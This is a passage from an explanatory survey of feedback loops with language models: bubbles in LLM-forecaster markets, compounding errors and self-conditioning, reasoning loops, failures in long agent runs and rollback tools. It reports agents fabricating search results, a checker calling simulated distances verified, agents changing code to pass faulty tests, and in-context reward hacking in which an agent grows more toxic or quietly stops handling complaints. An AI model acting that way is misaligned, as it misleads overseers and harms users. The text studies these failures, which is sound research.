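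With a memory of three answers, the models reproduced the broad difference between the two markets. Under negative feedback, human groups usually settled within 10 rounds and GPT-4 within 10 to 15. GPT-3.5 took about 25 rounds, and its swings sometimes grew before they shrank. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, as did one of the human groups shown, while GPT-3.5 produced long, slow swings.

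The researchers also estimated how much of the latest price change forecasters added to their forecasts. For people, the average was 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. GPT-4's averages were close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did under positive feedback. Copies of the same model resembled one another more than the human participants did.

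Memory mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. When GPT-4 could read only its latest answer, neither market converged, even though the model could still see every past price. Only its earlier reasoning was missing, so it apparently needed that reasoning to keep using a consistent forecasting method.

One of GPT-3.5's bubbles ended by accident. In round 39, with the price still rising, one copy's written explanation predicted a further rise, but its forecast was 2.5 units below its previous one. This stopped the price from rising. The other copies then gradually lowered their forecasts, and the price fell until the end of the run. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the odd forecast to the randomness setting, which they had put at its highest value.

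The researchers told every agent which kind of feedback it faced and described how the market worked, so a model could have connected "positive feedback" with trends because it had read about them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models could recognise a feedback loop from its effects. Leaving out the description, or giving the wrong one, would have tested whether a model could infer the sign of the loop from prices alone.

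Models also follow trends when no feedback loop justifies it. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave language models the past returns of individual stocks. Such returns tend to reverse, but the models expected recent trends to continue, and the researchers found this hard to correct. Some of the trend-following in the positive market therefore probably comes from the same tendency, which happens to suit that market.

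### Fifteen models and an asset worth 60

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a harder version of the positive market, taken from a human experiment published in 2008. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and money in the bank earns 5 per cent. An investor who values only the dividends would pay 3/0.05 = 60 for it, which economists call its fundamental price. The price rule is

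p(t) = (average forecast of p(t+1) + 3) / 1.05.

Since 1/1.05 equals 20/21, this is the earlier positive rule without the random term. But the forecasts are now for the following period, and the forecasters know prices only up to the period before the current one, so they have to forecast two periods ahead.

This extra delay can make a stable forecasting rule unstable. In an example with starting prices of 50 and 51, everybody forecasts by extending the straight line through the last two prices. When they forecast one period ahead, the next five prices are 52.4, 54.1, 55.9, 57.9 and 59.9, and the later swings around 60 slowly die out. When they forecast two periods ahead, they add the latest change twice, and the next five prices are 53.3, 58.1, 67.3, 84.4 and 115.8.

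Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of the same model in each market and 50 periods per run. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate, and that a higher forecast led their pension fund to buy more of the asset. They did not receive the price formula. No forecast could exceed 1,000, but an agent learned of this cap only when it tried to go higher. A run counted as a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The table shows the human groups and the models with the most distinctive results. Its last column is the number of periods the price took to halve after its peak.

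| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | – | – |
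| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Ten models produced no bubbles, but only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very near 60. In the other seven, at least 79 per cent of the agents made forecasts that were biased according to a standard statistical test. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human groups in how often and how far it overpriced the asset, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast and took longer to collapse.

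A bubble can form even when every forecast is correct. If everyone expects the distance from 60 to grow by 5 per cent each period, the price rule makes that happen. The market thus has many self-fulfilling paths, just as the bank-run function had several fixed points. Saxena and colleagues therefore checked whether the bubbles grew faster than 5 per cent. By their test, nearly all of Qwen3-14B's did, but only 17 per cent of o3's. A price can't climb from about 60 to 810 in eight periods at such a slow rate, so the o3 figure is probably low because the test had so few periods of data.

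The researchers suggest that for bubbles to form, a model has to extrapolate aggressively and be of middling ability, good enough to fit a curve to the prices but not to work out that the asset is worth 60. In runs with bubbles, the agents' explanations more often described curved or percentage growth and less often mentioned a fundamental price. Fifteen models is a small sample for a claim with two conditions. By the arithmetic above, extending a straight line two periods ahead is enough to produce a bubble if every agent does it.

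Gemini-3-Flash's constant forecast of 60 is also limited evidence that it reasoned about the other forecasters, because a model can get 60 from the textbook formula of dividing the dividend by the interest rate. The formula gives the right forecast here because the other five agents are copies that use it too.

### What happened when reasoning was switched off

Qwen3-14B has a setting that turns its written reasoning on or off while everything else about the model stays the same. It formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with reasoning off. This is strong evidence that the reasoning caused the bubbles.

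With reasoning switched off, 90 per cent of the agents still made biased forecasts, but their errors didn't reinforce one another. When Saxena and colleagues then encouraged the non-reasoning model to look for quadratic or exponential trends, it formed bubbles in 52 per cent of 40 runs. More elaborate extrapolation therefore seems to explain part of reasoning's effect in this market, though the changed prompt may also have influenced the forecasts in other ways.

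The result doesn't extend to reasoning in general, because GPT-5 Mini also reasons and stayed near 60. Reasoning can lead a model to the value of the asset or to a curve that fits past prices better. Extending such a curve is a reasonable way to forecast a series that forecasts don't affect, which is the only kind in the pre-training data. In this market, however, six agents that fit the same curve push the price along it.

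### Six different models in one market

A real market would contain different models, so Saxena and colleagues also tested a market with six: Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only the first two had formed bubbles in single-model markets. Outcomes varied widely across 50 runs with identical settings.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with the volatility early in the run | 30% |
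| Bubble, with the volatility late in the run | 12% |
| Bubble, with volatility throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and a calm price | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of the runs, sometimes only after 25 quiet periods. The share was 55 per cent in 20 runs with much less randomness in the models' answers, so a high randomness setting doesn't explain the bubbles.

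A simplified market suggests why the outcome is so uncertain. Some of the six agents extend the price trend in a straight line two periods ahead, and the rest always forecast 60. If three agents follow the trend, every disturbance eventually dies out, but if four do, the swings grow. Two bubble-prone models are therefore too few to destabilize the market unless two others join them, and small differences early in a run can decide whether that happens.

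The prices show that some of the calm models also raised their forecasts. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 657 (the paper puts the limit at 654.5), even with the other four models forecasting the cap of 1,000. The actual prices went well above this limit.

Saxena and colleagues tested only one such mixture. When five of the six agents were copies of Qwen3-14B, bubbles formed in every run whatever the sixth model was, so mixing models doesn't always make a market unpredictable.

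### When it pays to abandon the right price

In the markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend when the price moved away. The switch was reasonable because a perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, while an error of seven units or more earned nothing. An agent that kept forecasting 60 would have earned nothing in any period with a price of 67 or higher.

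| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen3-14B agents | Periods from start to peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| A sixth Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 Mini at first combined its estimate of the asset's value with the trend, and only later relied on extrapolation alone. Its cautious forecasts slowed the bubble, but it earned fewer points than the agents around it because the scoring rewarded only accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other agents' forecasts and basing its own on them, and it earned more points than those around it.

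Each agent's forecast also affects the price the others face. The price rule divides the sum of the six forecasts by 6.3, so an agent that raises its forecast from 60 to 200 raises the current price by about 22 units. The other agents then see a steeper trend and raise their forecasts further. Following the trend is sensible for an agent when the other five already do. But it removes one of the forecasts that were pulling the price back towards 60, and the scoring doesn't penalize the agent for this. Similarly, each firm in the Beer Game reduced its own costs in a way that could raise costs for the whole supply chain.

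Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash amplified the market's volatility and GPT-5 Mini dampened it. The evidence for dampening is clearer, because bubbles took about two and a half periods longer to form with GPT-5 Mini than with six Qwens. With Gemini-3-Flash, they formed only half a period sooner than with the Qwens, though they collapsed noticeably faster.

Neither model fully worked out the loop. An agent that perfectly predicted the actions of the five Qwen3-14B agents would have earned close to 1,300 points a period, and Gemini-3-Flash earned well under half of that. Its result is still better evidence of reasoning about feedback than a steady forecast of 60, because Gemini-3-Flash had to infer the agents' habits from the prices and could not get them from a valuation formula.

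### What the models already knew about the experiment

To check whether the models were recalling the 2008 paper, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' explanations for telltale words, such as its authors' names. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment, state its main result, and guess how high the bubbles went, repeating each question five times.

OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini-3-Flash identified the experiment and its main result, and Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the result. The other ten models, including Qwen3-14B, identified neither. In its 1,800 explanations, o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times and named one author. None of the models reported that the bubbles had come close to 1,000, and most guessed between 100 and 300.

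These checks make it unlikely that the models were replaying the published results. The bubbles rose far above the heights that any model guessed. Gemini-3-Flash knew that human groups had produced bubbles, but still forecast 60 when grouped with copies of itself. Qwen3-14B, which behaved most like people, showed no knowledge of the paper.

They don't rule out more general kinds of recall. A model may have read a paper without being able to name it from its instructions, and every model has surely read about bubbles, trends and the value of a dividend. Recall may also help explain Gemini-3-Flash's success among the Qwens, because its explanations sometimes cited the price equation, which it had not been given. Saxena and colleagues compare it to an experienced trader who uses what he knows while responding to the current market. That seems a fair description of its forecasts, but the model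 may have remembered how forecasts set the price and inferred only how the others forecast. GPT-5 Mini recognised the experiment too, so it is unclear how much of Gemini-3-Flash's advantage over it came from better reasoning.

### When the agents trade instead of forecasting

In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), orders to buy and sell set the price. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5 per cent and a share paid 0.7 on average. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14, a price the agents knew from the start. Since 0.7/0.05 is also 14, a share's fundamental value stayed the same throughout.

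When twenty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded, the price was typically about 0.7 units away from 14. The typical distance was 0.9 for GPT-4o, 5.1 for GPT-3.5, and 20.7 for the average price in 19 human markets. These distances are square roots of the mean squared errors that the paper reports. When the researchers mixed six models in one market, a bubble formed in one of three runs and peaked lower than in the human markets. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models trade more rationally than people and should not replace them in such experiments.

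Other researchers did not reproduce this calm in nearly the same market. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which used 14 models and 20 periods, the average price rose well above 14 before falling back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical distance from 14 was 4.3 units and GPT-4o's was 5.3, about six times the distances in the earlier study. This happened even though the prompt printed in the paper states that the share is always worth exactly 14. The two studies differ in length and wording, and nobody has established which difference matters. Whether bubbles form evidently depends on such details as well as on the model.

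Results also vary between closely related models. Llama 3.1 70B was typically 10.7 units away from 14, the worst of the 14 models, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B was 0.2 units away.

The agents often wrote in their notes that the price was too high. Ouyang and Sui had another language model rate these notes for signs of 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes were much more likely to describe buying an overpriced share to resell it later. This plan can work as long as others follow it. The rules also limit agents that judge the price too high, because nobody can sell shares they don't own. Such an agent can sell its four shares, but then it has no way to push the price down.

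Ouyang and Sui then changed the agents' instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the price (apparently an average) was 17.0. Encouraging agents to chase trends raised it to 22.3, and discouraging this lowered it to 15.4. They suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions for trading agents. But all the agents in a market received the same instruction, and an agent that keeps forecasting 14 while others chase the trend may do as badly as one that kept forecasting 60 in the market of Qwen agents.

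They also consider whether the models were reproducing their training data, since finance textbooks describe this kind of market and its bubbles. They answer that the price patterns arise from the interaction of many agents, respond to changed instructions, and differ greatly between models. This does not rule out recall, because agents that had each learned from text to chase rising prices would also produce a bubble together. But it does show that the models need not have stored the bubble as a whole, only the habit of chasing rising prices.

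## When a model's own errors and repetitions return as input

A language model's own text influences what it writes next because that text joins its context. In pre-training, the context never contained the model's own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

Suppose a model keeping a running total writes 57 instead of 67. If it adds the next number to 57, the new total and all later ones will be ten too low, even if every further addition is right. The damage is greater if an error in the context makes other errors more likely, but the model can limit it by noticing the error and correcting the total.

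### How errors add up

The simplest case is a run in which every step is right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. A run of n steps then has no errors with probability pⁿ, and this falls to a chosen level s after

n = ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of no error | Steps with a 90% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
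| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of single steps make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks minor on such a test but allows tasks ten times as long.

Suppose that errors encourage further errors. Let h be the share of the model's earlier answers that were wrong, and let its error rate at the next step be 0.01 + 0.8h. This has the same form as the bank-run function, and its fixed point is 5 per cent. The model's average error rate starts at 1 per cent, reaches about 3.6 per cent after a hundred steps and slowly approaches 5. If the 0.8 were 1 or more, the error rate would keep climbing. The chance of 69 error-free steps is still even, because the extra errors begin only after the first one.

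Errors accumulate less when the model can correct them. If a correct total has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of correcting a wrong total at the next step, the share of wrong totals levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or 4.8 per cent. After 693 steps, the total is right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent without any correction.

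### Must step-by-step generation diverge?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that a model which writes one token at a time can't be reliable over long answers. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong") reproduces one of his posts making this argument. If each token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Training can make e smaller, he writes, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely".

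LeCun called auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" on slides at Harvard (LeCun, 2024) and New York University (LeCun, 2025). The later slide qualifies its formula with "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The interviewer then asked whether the process might correct itself.

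Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but argues that it assumes errors in real systems are independent and cannot be undone. The second assumption matters more, because in the repair example the total is still right about 95 per cent of the time even though new errors arrive independently at a constant rate. A comment under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives an everyday example of repair, in which a model reasoning in writing makes a wrong estimate, revises it and reaches the right answer.

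Whether a model can recover from an error depends on the task. A wrong line in a draft calculation does no harm if a later line corrects it, because only the final answer counts. But later text can't undo an error if every token has to be right, or if the error was deleting a file. LeCun's formula describes tasks of this second kind. For other tasks, one has to measure how errors affect later steps and how often models repair them.

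### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose only difficulty would be keeping it up for a long time. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to report the running total. In an example from the paper with two words per turn, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) make 57, and then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring the total to −39. The total is a stock, and the task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

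The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when they did each task separately, but began to fail when they also had to carry a total forward.

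Accuracy fell from turn to turn, which could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. This tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own earlier errors in the context is called self-conditioning.

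Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy dropped as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from learning to continue text in the most likely way. A list of sums with many mistakes probably has a careless author, so its most likely next line contains another mistake, and a better predictor may pick up this pattern more readily. The model would then be treating errors in its own turns as evidence about who is writing, much as a model in the two-box game took its own choice as evidence about the prize. The experiment demonstrates the effect but can't confirm this explanation. Self-conditioning also can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early, because its history contained no errors until then.

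### Reasoning, rechecking and forgetting

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in models trained to do it. Qwen3's thinking versions were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, so these models may have learned to rely less on patterns in their context. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may let the model reason afresh each time.

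The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If they recalculated the total from the words, they bypassed their earlier errors instead of correcting them. This is possible because the words are still in the context, whereas an operator who has let too much water out of a tank can't put it back by recalculating.

Merely asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Step-by-step answers are harder to test, because a planted wrong answer contradicts the correct reasoning above it, and a model may then learn to rely less on its own reasoning. The effect remained when the researchers used a program to generate reasoning that matched the wrong answers.

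Telling models to recheck their previous total at each turn helped Gemma3 early in the run, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among many answers helped only slightly.

Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns worked much better, and the shorter the window, the longer the model lasted. A shorter window both removes old errors and shortens the context, so this test doesn't show which change helped. The short window also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. A retailer that could see only this week's stock would lose track of the beer it had already ordered. GPT-4's market failed to settle when the model could read only its latest answer.

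The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested got beyond six. With it, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never corrected, it made one in about 9,750 steps. It may also have made more errors and corrected some, and we can't tell which from the final answer. LeCun's formula fits this result if e is small enough, so we can't tell from the formula alone which lengths are out of reach. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably add more numbers.

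Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in published records of failed agents. They estimated from written descriptions of each failure that repeated earlier mistakes played a part in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a shopping simulation) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). An agent can also repeat a mistake because it misunderstands the task in the same way each time, and such failures would look much the same in these descriptions.

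### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

A model can get stuck without writing anything false. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, working on a puzzle about six two-letter words. The model correctly counted the ways to pair up the letters, then kept restating a condition given in the puzzle, that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order.

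The researchers tested nine reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make it pick other tokens more often.

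All nine models looped at low temperatures. Within each family, larger models looped less than smaller ones, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers at temperature zero, although it was trained to imitate the answers of QwQ-32B, a larger model that hardly looped. If it had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause of looping.

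Both models continued the puzzle answer after it was cut off where its final loop began. In five attempts at temperature zero, the student always got stuck again and the teacher never did, so the repetitive text in the context was not enough to make every model loop. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, according to GPT-5, compared with one of the student's.

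To find out how imperfect learning causes loops, the researchers trained small networks to walk through a diagram. A start point leads to a hub, five paths leave the hub, and only one reaches the goal. In the training walks, the walker at the hub took the correct path 70 per cent of the time and returned to the start the other 30 per cent.

Going back is easier to learn than choosing the right path. A network that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 70 per cent evenly among them, giving each 14 per cent, while going back keeps its 30 per cent. At temperature zero, the network then goes back every time, although this was the rarer choice in training. The same would happen with only three indistinguishable paths, since each would get 23 per cent. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. In a mathematical argument, restating a known fact is like going back, because it is easier than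 picking the next real idea from many options.

Loops also appeared when the choice was not hard to learn. In another version, the training walks chose among the five paths at random, so a perfect network would give each path a probability of 20 per cent. The trained network's probabilities differed slightly from this, and the same path remained the most probable in 96.7 per cent of successive visits to the hub. At temperature zero, these small differences made the network take the same few paths repeatedly, even after they had led to dead ends. Similarly, in a proof, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

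Raising the temperature lets a model leave a loop but doesn't help it learn the right path. In a variant of the hard task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 105.5 steps, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. In the task with random choices, the averages were 44.7 and 27.7. Pipis and colleagues therefore consider a higher temperature a reasonable remedy when the learning errors are small and a stopgap when they are large.

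Reinforcement learning lets a model practise continuing from its own text, which pre-training doesn't. The researchers could compare versions with and without it in only one model family, Phi-4, where a small amount of reinforcement learning barely changed how much the models looped.

### Loops that get harder to leave

Pipis and colleagues noticed that models became more confident in a repeated passage as they went on repeating it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured this positive feedback in small models. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score. If the repeated token's score exceeds its closest rival's by Δ, the rival is

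e^(−Δ/T)

times as likely as the repeated token at temperature T. The smallest Δ in each repetition marks the point where the model can most easily leave the loop.

Farid had GPT-2 continue 40 prompts at temperature zero, and 37 of the texts ended in a loop. Each repetition is weakest where Δ, the logit gap between the repeated token and its closest rival, is smallest. The median of this smallest Δ rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, the rival at the weakest point would be 49 per cent as likely as the repeated token in the second repetition, 0.9 per cent as likely in the sixth and 0.07 per cent as likely in the twentieth.

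In most loops, Δ then levelled off, so a model at any temperature T above zero would eventually leave the loop. The expected wait grows exponentially with Δ/T, however, so whether a loop is permanent in practice depends on how much text the model has left to write.

Larger models were harder to free from loops. Farid calculated the temperature at which half the loops would survive 16 repetitions, and it rose from 0.43 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 for one with a billion. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models got into loops less often, but they didn't measure how hard it was to get out. Both results can be true, though they also come from very different models.

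A high temperature, however, makes the text incoherent. GPT-2 did best at a temperature of 0.8, where 82 per cent of its outputs counted as coherent by Farid's statistical measures of repetition and surprise. Fewer than a quarter did at 0.6 and at 0.9.

Farid also tried to control the loops. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut looping from 68 to 6 per cent of outputs, but 94 per cent were still repetitive by the broader measure. Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and generating again removed all the exact loops, but 91 per cent of outputs were still repetitive. A controller that used feedback to adjust the temperature did no better than the best fixed setting. Farid argues that these methods change the randomness of sampling but leave the cause of the repetition in the context.

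The models in these loop measurements had at most a billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model, so the numbers don't carry over to current systems. Farid's only test of a reasoning model used Qwen3-0.6B on 18 school arithmetic problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It reached an answer 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.6, 28 per cent at 0.2 and 22 per cent at 1.0. At 0.2 it never repeated itself exactly, but in 13 of the 18 attempts it kept rephrasing the same step until it reached the token limit. A check for identical passages would miss this kind of loop.

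### Where long agent runs go wrong

An agent's context also contains the results of its actions, which could expose an error that the model can't find by rereading its own text. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, to see whether such results exposed errors. They traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it.

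The median error entered 18 per cent of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 42 per cent of runs, the error was a wrong decision made despite adequate information. In 26 per cent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. The error usually spread because an agent wrote it into a plan or a list of facts that other agents then used.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, no response fully removed the error. They usually changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem came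 back in another form.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the study includes only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study contains a hint that repairs are not rare. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the fatal error later than earlier human reviewers had, mostly because the agents had repaired the mistake that the reviewers had marked.

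The researchers also judged which safeguards would have caught the errors.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Fixing the task and its limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

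Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages reflect Claude's judgments about what might have helped. Claude annotated all the runs, and no human annotated a sample for comparison. An independent judge still plausibly has an advantage, because it doesn't have to continue the text that contains the error.

By the same judgement, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

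### Returning to an earlier state

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built and tested software that saves an agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can pick an earlier point and write a note about what it has learned. The software restores the context and files to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

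In one test, an agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and then list a set of files, including six damaged ones that it had to leave untouched. With the wrong setting, the listing tool overwrote the damaged files. An agent that could only continue from its current state met nine of the ten requirements, because it couldn't recreate the original files exactly. Another agent started over 26 times, lost its repairs each time and met eight. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, but it went back to just before the listing, kept its repairs and met all ten.

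AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. The researchers also continued each of 50 stuck runs from the same point with and without the software, and 30 per cent recovered with it, compared with 8 per cent without it. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

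The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding. It left the agent with no record of changes that were still in its workspace. Leaving out the note was also worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated what had failed. These results support Wang and colleagues' doubts about simply restoring an agent's state. They also show that adding a note can address those doubts, since the agent can then change its plan as well as its starting point.

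The tasks suited the method in two ways. Many involved steps that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as overwriting a source file, although every task could be solved without going back. After each submission, a checking program also showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study had no such program and seldom recognised their own errors.

Zhuang and colleagues' software restores only the workspace and can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service. If an agent orders goods by mistake and then rewinds, its context no longer contains the order, but the supplier still has it.

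## Side effects that grow over repeated rounds

A feedback loop can do harm even when the model succeeds at every step. Suppose an agent has to get as many reactions as possible to its posts on Twitter. It reads its earlier posts, makes the next one more controversial, and gets more reactions. The posts also become more toxic, but the task doesn't penalize toxicity.

The example comes from Pan, Jones and colleagues' 2024 machine-learning conference paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They use "in-context reward hacking" to describe a model in use optimising a goal, possibly an unstated one, and creating harmful side effects in the process. In ordinary reward hacking, a model finds a loophole in the reward during training, and training then changes its parameters to exploit it. The Twitter agent's parameters stay the same, and only its context changes,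 because each round adds posts for it to learn from.

Pan and colleagues identify two processes that lead to this. In output refinement, the model keeps revising what it produces, as with the posts. In policy refinement, it changes how it goes about the task. For example, an agent running a shop might notice that its balance falls whenever it answers a complaint, because answering usually leads to a refund. It could word its answers more and more discouragingly (output refinement) or stop opening complaints (policy refinement). Someone reading the agent's messages might notice the discouraging answers, but no message would show that it had stopped opening complaints.

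### Why one round is not enough

Suppose a post starts with a toxicity score of 2 per cent and each rewrite raises the score by a quarter of its current value. The score is 2.5 per cent after the first rewrite, 4.9 after the fourth, 6.1 after the fifth and 18.6 after the tenth. The model would pass a safety test with a 5 per cent limit if the test covered four rounds or fewer, but fail if it covered five or more.

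Adding more test prompts doesn't reveal these side effects if the prompts are fixed in advance. The tenth rewrite depends on the previous nine and on how readers reacted to them, but a stored prompt can only contain posts that the model being tested didn't write. Pan and colleagues conclude that tests on static datasets miss the feedback effects and therefore the most harmful behaviour.

The Twitter example also depends on toxic posts getting more reactions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are language models and found that toxic users got more engagement than others, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But 80 per cent of the toxic users got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. An agent that learned only from reactions to its own posts would usually have found little reason to become more toxic,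 while one that copied popular users might have concluded that toxicity increases engagement. The remaining 20 per cent got far more engagement on their toxic posts, so a loop like the one in the Twitter example could start with them.

Published repetitions of the Twitter experiment with newer models are hard to find. The closest follow-up, *COBALT* (2026), had models revise their code after seeing the results of tests, some of which were wrong. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Adding faulty tests to the training data reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained. The result shows that current models still follow a bad signal over several rounds. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because the harm is a wrong program, which correct tests would expose.

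Papers have also used the term more broadly and more narrowly. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, uses "in-context reward hacking" for loops where one model both writes and judges. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes feedback from users' goals, the environment or a separate evaluator. The broader definition fits the Twitter agent better because its readers judge its output.

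### Text that passes from model to model

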